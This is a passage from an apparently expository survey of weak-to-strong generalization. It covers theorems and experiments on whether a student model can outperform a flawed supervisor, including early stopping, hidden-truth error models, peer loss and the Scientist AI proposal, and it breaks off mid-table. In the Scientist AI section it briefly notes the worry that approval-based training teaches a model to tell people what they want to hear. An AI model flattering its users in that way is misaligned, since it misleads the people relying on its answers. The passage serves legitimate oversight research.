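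However, Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem measures misfit in the opposite direction from ordinary training, which matters because the Kullback-Leibler divergence isn't symmetric. Ordinary training on log loss reduces the divergence from the supervisor's probabilities to the student's. That mainly penalizes a student for giving a low probability to something the supervisor gives a high one. The theorem requires the student to reduce the divergence from its own probabilities to the supervisor's, which mainly penalizes it for giving a high probability to something the supervisor gives a low one. This reversed loss also needs a supervisor that gives probabilities. If a human rater just answers "yes", any student that allows some chance of "no" has an infinite loss. So the theorem fits one model supervising another much better than it fits people labelling examples for a chatbot.

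The convexity requirement causes a second difficulty. A classifier's last layer usually turns a weighted sum into a probability with a fixed S-shaped curve, and averaging two such classifiers generally doesn't produce another of the same kind. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by giving the student k last layers and averaging their outputs. The guarantee is then weaker by a term that shrinks like 1/√k.

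Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the method with 100 last layers, using the small language model GPT-2 to supervise its three larger versions on four text-classification datasets. Every student had a lower loss on the correct answers than its supervisor. Larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss, as the theory predicts. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this to the students being unable to match the correct answers exactly, since even students trained on correct labels had a noticeable loss. When they measured errors against the best available student instead of the correct answers, the misfit and the gain were much closer.

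The theorem about losses still applies when the loss is reversed or the last layers are averaged. The researchers point out that if the set of models the student can learn includes the supervisor, the trained student will be identical to the supervisor and the misfit will be zero. They also don't guarantee better accuracy, since a lower loss against the truth usually, but not always, comes with more correct answers.

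### Stopping before the error arrives

A student that could express the supervisor's errors may still avoid most of them if it learns the truth faster than the errors. The simplest case is a model whose output is linear in its weights, starting from zero and trained on squared loss in very small steps. Its function splits into separate components, each with a strength s that depends on how much a small change in the weights changes that component. In each component, gradient descent closes the gap between the student and the labels at a rate proportional to both s and the remaining gap, so after training time t the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of that component.

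Suppose the truth lies in a component of strength 1 and the supervisor's error in one of strength 0.01. The table's last column also assumes the truth is twice as large as the error.

| Training time | Share of the truth learned | Share of the error learned | Student's squared error, relative to the supervisor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 54% |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 50 | over 99% | 39% | 15% |
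| 500 | over 99% | 99% | 99% |

At time 5 the student has learned nearly all of the truth and hardly any of the error. By time 500 it has become a model of the supervisor, as the theorem about losses implies it eventually will. The restricted student is the extreme case, where the error has a strength of zero, so the student would never learn it however long it trained.

Training ten times too long, until time 50, still removes 85% of the supervisor's squared error because of the hundredfold difference in strength. If the error had a strength of 0.5, the student would have learned 92% of it by time 5, and even at the best stopping time the student would have 46% of the supervisor's squared error.

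The supervisor's labels don't show when to stop training. In the example, the student's loss on those labels falls quickly until about time 5, then slowly until the end, and a test set labelled by the same supervisor would show the same pattern. A developer who stopped at the bend in the curve could be making a mistake, because the curve would look identical if the supervisor were right and the slow component were a subtle part of the truth. In that case, stopping at time 5 would leave 95% of that part unlearned. A small set of correct labels would distinguish the two cases.

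### Why a supervisor's error might be slow to learn

The calculation assumes that the truth is in a fast component and the error in a slow one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives a model where this happens on its own. The supervisor and the student are both two-layer networks, but the student has many more neurons. In both networks, the weights in the bottom layer are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the top layer.

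The supervisor trains on the truth and makes errors because it has too few neurons. The student then trains on the supervisor's outputs, and each component follows the same 1 − e^(−st) formula. With early stopping, which the result requires, the student's error can fall to roughly the square of the supervisor's, where an error of 1 means doing as badly as a model that always answers zero. A supervisor with an error of 1% could therefore train a student with an error of around 0.01%. The student's error provably can't be lower than three quarters of the square of the supervisor's.

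The students in this model start with no knowledge, so the prior knowledge that Burns and colleagues point to can't be the only possible explanation.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, locate the supervisor's error and calculate how long the student can train before learning it. Their inputs are points on a sphere in d dimensions, and they sort the patterns that a function on the sphere can have by degree, with higher-degree patterns varying more rapidly across the sphere. Each additional degree multiplies the student's learning time by about d, so in 100 dimensions a degree-4 pattern takes about 10,000 times as long to learn as a degree-2 pattern.

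A supervisor with about d³ neurons can learn patterns up to roughly degree 3. If the truth is a pattern of degree 2, the supervisor gets most of it right, and its error is concentrated in patterns near the limit of what it can represent. The student learns the truth well before it learns those patterns. If it stops training between those two points, its error is proportional to 1/d², compared with 1/d for the supervisor. If it trains forever, its error rises to match the supervisor's exactly.

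Choosing when to stop is harder when the truth combines several patterns. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the truth is nearly all of degree 2, with a tiny part of degree 4, and the supervisor has enough neurons to learn both. If the truth were either part alone, the student's error could fall to the square of the supervisor's. But by the time the student has learned the tiny part, it has also begun to copy the supervisor's errors about the large one. In 100 dimensions, ignoring constants, the supervisor's error is about one in a million, so its square is about one in a trillion. The student's lowest error is about one in ten billion.

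The results are worse if the supervisor is too small to learn the degree-4 part at all. The labels then contain almost nothing about that part, so the student doesn't learn it however long it trains, and its error is at best a constant fraction of the supervisor's. Oliveira and Paquette conclude that the student can suppress the supervisor's variance but can't recover what the supervisor couldn't represent.

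Variance here means the errors that come from one supervisor's particular random neurons; another supervisor of the same size would make different errors. They are still systematic, because the same supervisor makes the same error every time it labels the same input. So early stopping can remove some systematic errors that relabelling by the same supervisor would not average out. But a forager who has never learned what the outline inside a white ball means seems closer to the supervisor that is too small, because any forager with the same training would make the same mistake.

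These results depend on approximations that Oliveira and Paquette haven't fully proved for their networks, although simulations in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions matched the formulas closely. The results also assume an infinitely wide student. In both papers, the student trains only its top layer, so it can't develop new features as an ordinary neural network does.

### Networks that learn their own features

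Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a student that does learn features. Each of their artificial images has three patches, two that carry information about the correct label and one that is noise. Some of the informative patches are easy to learn and others are hard. In a picture of a dog, for example, the face might be easy, and the tail hard because it is small or often out of view.

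The supervisor is a linear network, and on images with only hard patches it can't do better than chance. The student has an extra layer and could in principle classify every image correctly. When an image contains both an easy patch, such as a face, and a hard patch, such as a tail, the supervisor labels it correctly from the easy patch, and the student can use that label to learn the hard one. The student can then correctly classify images that show only the tail, where the supervisor would have guessed. If too few images contain both kinds of patch, the student can't learn the hard patches this way.

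In the regime with less data, the student can train until it fits nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, which it fits by memorizing the noise patches of individual images. If there are still enough images, it also learns the informative patches well enough to be nearly perfect on new images, a result called benign overfitting. The student does badly when there are too few images, because the memorized noise dominates.

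With abundant data, the student needs to stop training early. Oh and colleagues prove that it then reaches near-zero error on new images while still disagreeing with a noticeable share of the supervisor's labels. They also found in experiments, but did not prove, that training the student until it fitted all the labels brought its error back up to about the supervisor's level. One plausible explanation is that the supervisor's guesses on hard images depend on the noise patch in a regular way, so a student that sees enough of these guesses can learn the rule instead of memorizing each case.

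Other theorists have found that a student can improve on its supervisor without stopping early. *Provable weak-to-strong generalization via benign overfitting* considers a supervisor whose labels are barely better than random guesses, and finds that the student either generalizes or guesses at random. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies linear regression in which supervisor and student choose from the same set of functions and both train to completion. The student beats the supervisor exactly when the number of labels falls in an intermediate range. With too few labels it learns too little of the true function, and with too many it inherits the supervisor's noise.

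So limiting the number of labels can have the same effect as limiting training time. The same paper finds something similar for the student's size in random-feature networks. Whichever is scarcer, labels or neurons, determines how much of the supervisor's error the student leaves out, and adding more of the other only makes the student's estimates less noisy. These results agree with the Bayesian calculation, where the truth hypothesis is more probable until there are enough labels to outweigh its prior advantage. A developer who relies on such a limit could therefore lose the benefit by collecting more labels.

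### Errors surrounded by correct labels

A student may also be unable to copy an error because it treats similar inputs alike. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) develops this idea for labels that come from rough rules. For example, a developer might label every product review that contains the word "great" as positive, which gets "not great at all" wrong. Suppose the student has learned from other text that this phrase means much the same as "disappointing", "a let-down", "poor" and "not worth the money". Suppose also that reviews with those four phrases are labelled correctly. If the student has to give all five phrases the same answer, the correct answer, "negative", fits the labels best because it matches four of the five.

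The student averages over reviews that it treats as similar. Averaging over repeated labels of the same review wouldn't remove the rule's mistake, which is completely predictable from the input. Lang and colleagues call the student's correction of such mistakes pseudolabel correction. They use the same idea to explain why a student can do well on inputs that no rule covers, which they call coverage expansion. Both depend on a condition called expansion, which roughly requires inputs with a wrong label or no label to have many neighbours with correct labels.

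Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, restate the condition in a robust form. Every large enough group of inputs on one side of the line between correct and wrong labels must have enough neighbours on the other side, even if we ignore a small share of the links between them. Ignoring some links matters because real students sometimes treat similar inputs differently. Shin and colleagues argue that inputs containing both an easy and a hard pattern make correction possible. Oh and colleagues' student depends on the same kind of input.

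Whether a mistake has correctly labelled neighbours depends on which examples the student treats as similar. For a classifier that groups photographs by overall shape and colour, the young death cap's neighbours are puffballs and other young death caps. The forager labelled all of these "edible", so treating them alike reinforces his mistake. A classifier that had already learned something about fungi might group the young death cap with mature ones, which have the same cap and gills and which the forager correctly labelled "poisonous". With enough mature ones in the training set, the student could correct his mistake. The theorem therefore makes precise the idea that pretraining helps, but to check that its condition holds, a developer would need to know which examples the student treats as similar and which labels are wrong.

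A 2025 forum post, also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, compares such a student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. If the reader considers only grammatical sentences and most typos are ungrammatical, the reader can't learn to predict the typos and learns roughly the intended text. The post adds that even a student stronger than its supervisor may find it difficult to imitate the supervisor exactly, just as emulating an old games console takes a much more powerful computer than the console. According to the post, though, this protection would probably fail for a sufficiently strong student with enough data, which would learn the typos too.

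As a remedy, it proposes limiting how much the supervisor's labels can count in total. Each new label would shift the student's beliefs less than the one before, so even an unlimited number would provide no more than a fixed amount of evidence. In terms of the earlier calculation, if the prior favours the truth by 1,000 bits and all the labels together can supply at most 900, the student will still favour the truth over the supervisor hypothesis. The author admits that the formal details are rushed. A developer would also have to choose the limit without knowing the size of the prior, and a limit that is too low would stop the student from learning things that can be learned only from the labels.

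### When the student learns the error first

Early stopping preserves the supervisor's error if the student learns that error fastest. If the strengths in the linear example are swapped, so that the error has strength 1 and the truth 0.01, then at time 5 the student has learned 99% of the error and 5% of the truth. If the truth is twice as large as the error, as before, the student's squared error is then more than four times the supervisor's. The student's error falls with further training but never below the supervisor's, so no stopping time gives a gain. Medvedev and colleagues state the corresponding condition for their networks, that the student gains only if the supervisor's error lies in directions the student learns slowly.

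People's systematic errors may often be ones that a student learns quickly. For example, the length of an answer is much easier to pick up than its correctness. A shortcut that a person uses because it is easy is likely to be easy for a student to learn too, although what is easy for a person may not be easy for a network.

The random-feature theorems avoid this case because their supervisors train on correct labels and err in the fine detail that they have too few neurons to fit. A small language model that supervises a larger one might err in a similar way, and Burns and colleagues did see some benefit from stopping early. There is no particular reason to expect an ignorant or biased human supervisor to err in fine detail, so success with small models as supervisors would be weak evidence about human supervisors.

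Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) reach a negative result with a different argument in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They treat a language model as a mixture of hidden concepts, each a different way of answering. Fine-tuning should change the weight the model puts on each concept, but the only labels available come from a biased supervisor. They represent brief training on those labels as minimizing the student's squared error on the labels plus a multiple of its squared error on data from the original model. A larger multiple keeps the student closer to where it started, much as stopping earlier would.

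They prove that this student doesn't converge to the target as the data grow. Its error has a floor that depends on the biases in the supervisor's labels and the original model. Suppose the original model undervalues houses with pools by 10,000 and the appraiser overvalues them by 20,000. Giving the original model two thirds of the weight would produce the correct value, but any other weighting leaves an error that more data can't remove, and nothing in the data identifies the right weighting.

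This negative result is compatible with the positive theorems because Somerstep and colleagues ask whether the student eventually reaches the truth, while the positive theorems are about whether it gets closer than its supervisor. A student could close 90% of the gap and still not reach the truth. Oliveira and Paquette's early-stopped students don't reach it either, since their error can't fall below the square of the supervisor's as long as the supervisor stays the same. The negative result also depends on the assumption that a penalty for leaving the starting point approximates brief training well, which may not hold when the student learns truth and error at very different speeds.

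Somerstep and colleagues prove a similar limit for label refinement, where the developer shows the original model some of the supervisor's labels as examples and has it write new ones. If those examples are biased, the model may infer the wrong concept and write wrong labels. But the researchers also find a procedure that converges to the target in their framework. It uses deconvolution, which works backwards from mixed data to the separate sources behind them. The procedure needs both the original model's data and the supervisor's labels, and they describe it as idealized and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

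## The view that truth can be modelled as a hidden variable

A developer can also accept that every label is only a report by the supervisor, and try to infer the truth behind the reports. Statisticians call the truth in such a model a hidden variable, because nobody observes it directly but it helps to explain what they do observe. The model splits the probability of a label into two factors:

P(label | input) = Σ P(label | truth, input) × P(truth | input)

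The sum runs over the possible truths. Ordinary training estimates the left side, and a perfect estimate of it is a supervisor model. On the right, P(label | truth, input) is an error model, which describes how the supervisor reports each possible truth. P(truth | input) is the answer the developer wants, such as the probability that the mushroom in the photograph is poisonous, whatever the forager would write about it.

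For a young death cap, the left side is close to 100% for "edible". In the correct split, the mushroom is almost certainly poisonous and the forager labels nearly every white ball edible. A model with this split predicts his labels as well as any supervisor model, so its loss is just as low, but the developer reads the answer from its estimate of the truth instead of its prediction of the label. The forward procedure for known error rates works the same way, with an error model that the developer supplies. The methods in this section have to learn the error model from the labels as well.

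### Learning error rates from agreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the error rates of observers who fill in patient records when nobody knows the patients' true answers. The EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm estimates the true answers for each patient from the recorded ones, giving some observers' answers more weight than others'. It then re-estimates each observer's error rates by comparing their recorded answers with those estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

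This can work, even though it looks circular, because agreement between labellers carries information about their accuracy. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo label the same photographs, half of which show poisonous mushrooms. Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cleo 70%. Each is equally accurate on edible and poisonous mushrooms, and their mistakes are independent. Ana and Ben agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the photographs. They disagree on the other 26%, so their agreement score, the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate, is 0.48.

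For two labellers with accuracies a and b, this score always equals (2a − 1)(2b − 1), where 2a − 1 is the first labeller's edge over guessing and 2b − 1 is the second's. The edges are 0.8 for Ana, 0.6 for Ben and 0.4 for Cleo, so the scores are 0.48 for Ana and Ben, 0.32 for Ana and Cleo, and 0.24 for Ben and Cleo. The developer sees only the scores, and no one has established the correct label for any mushroom. If he multiplies the two scores that involve Ana and divides by the one that doesn't, Ben's and Cleo's edges cancel and leave the square of Ana's: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Her edge is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy 90%. The same calculation gives 0.36 for Ben and 0.16 for Cleo, so their accuracies are 80% and 70%.

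Two labellers aren't enough, because a score of 0.48 could come from edges of 0.8 and 0.6 or from 0.96 and 0.5. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for using three observers in medicine for this reason. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that three informative labels are also necessary and sufficient when the error rates vary from input to input.

Even with three labellers, the result depends on assuming which square root is the right one. The square root of 0.64 can also be −0.8, so the scores fit equally well if Ana is right 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Cleo 30%, and the edible and poisonous mushrooms are swapped. Developers rule this out by assuming that labellers do better than chance, but that assumption is false for the long proofs in the grading example. Three independent graders who are each right on 30% of long proofs have the same agreement scores as three who are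 each right on 70%. A developer who analysed the long proofs separately would conclude that the graders were fairly good and get about 78% of the verdicts wrong.

The truth also has to vary within the group of inputs that share an error rate. All young death caps are poisonous, so if the developer looks only at them, the foragers' agreement depends only on how often each forager says "edible". The foragers would agree just as often on a group of edible mushrooms if each of them said "edible" at the same rate.

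### Training a classifier at the same time

Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels for each case and doesn't produce a classifier for new ones. In *Learning From Crowds* (2010), Raykar, Yu and colleagues added a classifier, so that a case's features help to estimate its true label and the estimated labels help to train the classifier. They applied this to detecting cancer in medical images, where only a biopsy gives the ground truth and a developer usually has several radiologists' opinions instead.

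The model gives each radiologist a sensitivity, the chance of calling a malignant region malignant, and a specificity, the chance of calling a benign region benign. The algorithm starts from the share of radiologists who voted "malignant" on each region. It then alternates as before, but also retrains the classifier each round on the current probabilities. A radiologist's vote shifts the log odds of cancer by an amount that depends on both rates. In one simulation, the best of five radiologists had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the three weakest had rates between 55% and 65%. At those rates, the best radiologist's vote shifts the log odds more than twice as far as the three weak votes put together. If that radiologist says "malignant", the three weak ones say "benign", and the classifier puts the chance of cancer at 50%, the model gives an 86% chance of cancer, whereas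 a majority vote would label the region benign.

Raykar and colleagues measured how often a classifier ranks a malignant region above a benign one. In this simulation, the figure was 91.3% for their method, 88.2% for a classifier trained on majority votes and 91.5% for one trained on biopsy results, but they generated the simulated votes from the same error model that the algorithm assumes. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the figure was 87.9% for their method, 82.8% for training on majority votes and 90.9% for training on biopsy results. Their method closed more than half of the gap between the other two, although 75 lesions is a small sample.

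They acknowledge that neither of their assumptions about radiologists is entirely true. Some radiologists are especially good at detecting particular kinds of lesion, so their error rates depend on the image. Radiologists' answers are also not independent given the truth, since nearly all radiologists recognize an advanced cancer.

### Labellers who share a mistake

A lack of independence distorts the estimated accuracies more when labellers make the same mistakes. Suppose Ben and Cleo learned from the same faulty guidebook. Their accuracies are still 80% and 70%, but they are now both wrong on 16% of the photographs, compared with 6% if their mistakes were independent. They now agree on 82% of the photographs, so their score rises from 0.24 to 0.64. Ana's mistakes are still independent of theirs, so the two scores involving her stay the same. The developer repeats the calculation and gets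 very different accuracies.

| Forager | Real accuracy | Estimate if mistakes are independent | Estimate if Ben and Cleo share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| Ben | 80% | 80% | 99% |
| Cleo | 70% | 70% | 83% |

The method now rates the best forager as the worst. Ben's estimated accuracy is so high that his vote outweighs the other two combined, so the inferred truth always matches his answer. That answer is right 80% of the time, whereas Ana's alone would have been right 90%.

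With only three foragers, the developer can't tell from the scores that two of them share mistakes, because three accuracies can fit these three scores exactly. A fourth, independent forager would help, because four foragers have six agreement scores but only four accuracies. If two of them shared mistakes, usually no set of accuracies would fit all six scores. But if all of the foragers had used the guidebook, the method would estimate how often each one's labels match the guidebook. It recovers whatever hidden variable best explains the agreement between labellers, which can be a shared error rather than the truth.

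### Separating claims from facts

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to advanced AI in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They develop Scientist AI, a design first described in 2025 for a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. They worry that training a model to imitate human text also teaches it human drives, and that rewarding it for people's approval teaches it to tell them what they want to hear.

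In the proposed remedy, a program rewrites each source before training to distinguish communication acts, such as a person claiming something in a certain place on a certain date, from statements of fact. Most text becomes a communication act. Only direct measurements, the results of computations, proven statements, and hypotheses whose truth is unknown take the factual form. The forager's label would therefore enter the data as "a forager wrote that this mushroom is edible", and "this mushroom is edible" would be a hidden variable. The result of a laboratory test for the mushroom's toxins could enter as a fact.

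The system then learns to approximate Bayesian probabilities for all these statements, given the data and a prior. A user can ask about the communication act to learn what foragers say, or about the fact to learn whether the mushroom is safe. For harder questions, a second component proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the system averages its predictions over them.

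This lets the developer ask for P(truth | input) directly, which an ordinary student trained on labels doesn't allow. But Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting program must do without providing an algorithm for it. They also recognize that a statement's wording can't fix its meaning, so the wider pattern of evidence must. Their system could learn to treat "this mushroom is edible" as meaning that experienced foragers call it edible. A developer who asked about facts would then still get answers about what people say. Even an honest answer could be wrong if the data or the prior were poor.

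### Why the labels do not fix the split

The main objection to all of these methods is that the labels determine only the combined result of the truth and the errors. If a supervisor's numerical label is the truth plus an error, a developer can add any function of the input to the truth and subtract it from the error, and every label stays the same. The appraiser's 20,000 for a pool could be part of the truth or part of the error. *Accuracy Is Not Value* points out that the same holds for any number of supervisors, because the developer can subtract the function from all of their errors at once. Comparing their labels therefore shows how their errors differ but can't reveal an error they all share.

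The labels therefore never change the Bayesian odds between such explanations. A prior that favours simple explanations may not help. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a related result about preferences in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat a person's behaviour as the result of what the person wants and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Almost any wants fit the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Some absurd explanations are also about as simple as any other. One is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, and another is that the person is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite. For the forager, the corresponding explanation is that he never makes a mistake, which requires no error model.

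Christiano reaches a similar conclusion in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He supposes that a developer has unlimited computing power and knows what a person would do in every situation. Even then, working out what the person wants would require a model of their mistakes. The most accurate model of the person does not help, because it reproduces the mistakes without marking them as mistakes.

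### Unknown error rates

*Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates* (Bakshi and Maity, 2023) proves that the problem arises even when the supervisor's errors are very simple. In its setting, the supervisor's error rates are the same for every input of a given class, and the developer knows how common each class is but not the error rates. If there are two classes, the developer also knows that the error rates add up to less than 1. The paper proves that, under these assumptions, the labels determine the best classifier only if there are exactly two classes and they are equally common.

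In the machine-parts example, suppose the developer knows that 20% of the parts are flawed. A student learns from the labels that the reviewer flags 35% of the parts with a certain scratch and 20% of the parts without it. Four parts in fifteen have the scratch, so the reviewer flags 24% of all parts. Two accounts of the reviewer fit all of these numbers.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
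|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws he misses | 20% | 60% |
| Share of sound parts he wrongly flags | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that a scratched part is flawed | 36% | 75% |
| Chance that an unscratched part is flawed | 14% | 0% |
| Best decision about scratched parts | accept | reject |

The developer could never learn which account is true from more labels of the same kind. If exactly half the parts were flawed, he wouldn't need to know, because he could use the overall share of flags, which he can observe directly, as the threshold for rejecting a part. The right threshold is halfway between the flag rates for certainly flawed and certainly sound parts, and the overall share would also be at that midpoint.

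This explains the success and the limits of peer loss, a method that Liu and Guo (2020) designed for unknown error rates in *Peer Loss Functions*. They adapted it from research on paying people for honest reports that nobody can check, where the payment depends on how a report compares with other people's. Peer loss is the ordinary loss on an example minus the loss from pairing a randomly chosen input with the label of another randomly chosen example. A student that always gives the most common label gains nothing, because it agrees with the random labels as often as with the examples' own labels. Liu and Guo prove that the expected peer loss on the noisy labels equals that on the correct labels multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. The multiplier is the same for every student, so the student that does best on the noisy labels also does best on the correct ones.

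However, the student that does best on peer loss isn't always the most accurate. When mistakes count equally, peer loss favours the student with the lowest sum of two rates, the share of flaws it misses and the share of sound parts it rejects. Accuracy weights these rates by how common flawed and sound parts are, so the two goals match only when the classes are balanced. Otherwise, Liu and Guo guarantee that the student's error rate exceeds the best possible by no more than the difference between the class shares. For the machine parts this is 60 percentage points, which makes the guarantee useless, since accepting every part would be wrong only 20% of the time. They also give a weighted version that recovers the most accurate classifier, but the correct weight depends on the reviewer's error rates. It is 0.19 for the careful reviewer and 0.77 for the careless one.

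Peer loss often did well in Liu and Guo's experiments. On a balanced version of the Splice data set, with 40% of the labels in each class flipped, it was 82% accurate, compared with 63% for ordinary training. Liu and Guo suggest balancing the data in practice. But as Bakshi and Maity point out, a developer who knows nothing about the true class shares can't verify that the classes are balanced. Peer loss also assumes that the error rates don't depend on the input, so it doesn't protect against the forager's mistake about white balls.

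### Two worlds that call for opposite decisions

The missing information can matter even when the developer only wants to choose between supervisors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* describes two worlds in which each of two supervisors gives the same labels, but the developer should choose a different supervisor in each world. Each input has three independent features, u, v and z, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One supervisor answers 2u + z + v and the other answers −2u + z − v. The student can see u and z but not v. The truth is u/2 + v in one world and −u/2 − v in the other.

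| Average squared error | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor who answers 2u + z + v | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on that supervisor | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor who answers −2u + z − v | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on that supervisor | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Training on the supervisor who answers 2u + z + v makes the predictions worse in one world and better in the other. If the developer mixes the two sets of labels, that supervisor should get five eighths of the weight in one world and three eighths in the other. The paper proves that, without correct labels, no method of deciding whether training on a given supervisor will help can do better than a coin toss in the less favourable world, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs and any number of trial students.

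### What restores the truth

Advocates of hidden-truth models can reply that these results rule out only learning from labels alone, and that developers usually know more than the labels. The three-labeller calculation avoids the problem by assuming that errors are independent and that labellers are better than chance. Another common assumption is that the data include anchor points, which are inputs whose class is certain. If the developer knew that unscratched parts were always sound, he could measure the reviewer's false-flag rate on those parts. The rate would be 20%, which fits only the careless reviewer.

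In *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022) assume a known upper limit on the error rates. Like Cheng and colleagues, they use this limit to relabel the clearest examples. They then train a network on these examples to predict how the supervisor errs on each input. Their method depends on the supervisor making similar mistakes on the unclear examples.

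If the supervisors are themselves trained models, the developer may know how they were trained. *Accuracy Is Not Value* shows that knowing the training rules exactly can reveal the parts of the truth that the training preserved, but not the parts that it erased for every supervisor. Nobody knows as much about how a human rater learned to judge answers. The paper also notes that the developer can't verify such assumptions without correct labels.

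Correct labels are the most dependable remedy, and choosing between supervisors may take only a few of them. If the developer knew that one of the two worlds above was real, he could identify it from a single exact label, because the two truths have opposite signs on every input. Otherwise, he can use exact labels to estimate the best mixture. By the paper's bound, 100 of them keep the expected squared error within 0.0225 of the best mixture's. With none, the excess is at least 0.25 in the less favourable world. The number of labels needed grows with the number of supervisors rather than the number of features the student uses. These results cover students whose output is linear in the labels, and the paper's experiments use only artificial data.

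As with the long proofs, a random check can miss the inputs that matter. If young death caps appear in one photograph in a thousand, an expert who checks 500 photographs at random has a 61% chance of never seeing one.

Scientist AI gets correct labels from its measurements, computations and proofs. It can use them to learn how reliable people are on questions that someone has checked. For a million lines of code that no person can evaluate, it would have to assume that people's errors follow the same pattern as on shorter programs, which the labels can't confirm.

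## When image classifiers learn their labellers' mistakes

Early stopping can protect a student only if the student learns the truth before it learns its supervisor's mistakes. Researchers have mostly studied this order in small image classifiers, because they can take a data set with reliable labels, corrupt some of them, and see which labels the network fits first. The early results looked good for early stopping, but they came from random errors, which are harder for a network to learn than the mistakes people make.

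### Networks can memorize random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how many wrong labels a network can learn. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten categories such as cats and trucks. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained ordinary networks with their usual settings. One network matched 100% of the random labels, but its accuracy on the test photographs was about 10%, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, another network matched 95% of the random labels.

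Networks of this size can therefore fit any set of mistakes a labeller might make on the training images, so we can't count on limited capacity to keep the mistakes out. But random labels contain no pattern, so the networks could fit them only by memorizing individual images. The experiment doesn't show whether a network would learn a labeller's habits, or how early in training it would do so.

### Random mistakes come late

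Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with random ones. Accuracy on new images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, and then fell. The researchers also measured the share of images where a change too small for a person to notice would flip the network's answer. This share rose greatly as the networks began fitting the random labels, which suggests that the networks were replacing a simple function with a more complicated one.

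In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and looked separately at the mislabelled images. Early in training, their network gave the true category for many of these images, but later it switched to the wrong labels.

Their explanation starts from the log loss, under which each example changes the weights in proportion to the gap between the student's prediction and the label. At first these gaps are all about the same size, so the correctly labelled majority determines which way the weights move. As the student learns to predict the correct labels, the gaps on those labels shrink and the gaps on the wrong ones grow. Eventually the wrong labels affect the weights more than the correct ones do, and the student memorizes them. Liu and colleagues proved that this happens even in a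 simple linear classifier with many input dimensions.

They then used the early phase to improve training by adding a loss term that keeps the student's answers close to a running average of its earlier ones. With 40% of the labels flipped, this raised test accuracy from 82% to 89%.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested much heavier noise by adding 100 randomly labelled digits for every correctly labelled MNIST digit. About 11 of every 101 labels were then correct, compared with the 10.1 expected by chance, yet their best network still classified over 90% of the test digits correctly. The effects of the random labels roughly cancel out, so the correct labels have a weak but consistent influence on training. More noise requires more correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when random ones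 outnumbered them ten to one, and about 10,000 when the ratio was fifty to one.

Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the correct one, as the theory of averaging predicts. But in all of these experiments, errors could depend on an image's category and not on the image itself, so they didn't test mistakes like those of a forager who mislabels death caps only when they are young and white.

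### Mistakes made by people

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to relabel the CIFAR training photographs. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, for three cents per batch of ten. The original labels are very reliable, so the researchers could tell which new labels were wrong.

A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote of the three workers was wrong 9% of the time. The workers shared some of their mistakes. The published error rates imply that all three gave the same wrong label to roughly 240 images. If their mistakes had been independent and spread evenly over the wrong categories, we would expect three or four such images.

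Part of this overlap comes from similar categories, such as cars and trucks, which workers often confused. To test whether the image itself also mattered, Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each true category into five groups of similar pictures and compared the workers' mistakes across the groups. If only the category mattered, the groups would show the same pattern of mistakes, but the patterns differed by a statistically significant amount in nine of the ten categories.

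The researchers then made an artificial copy of each set of labels. They confused each pair of categories as often as the workers had, but chose which images to mislabel at random. The same kind of network, trained on correct labels, gets 92.9% of the test images right.

| CIFAR-10 training labels | Wrong labels | Test accuracy, human mistakes | Test accuracy, artificial copy |
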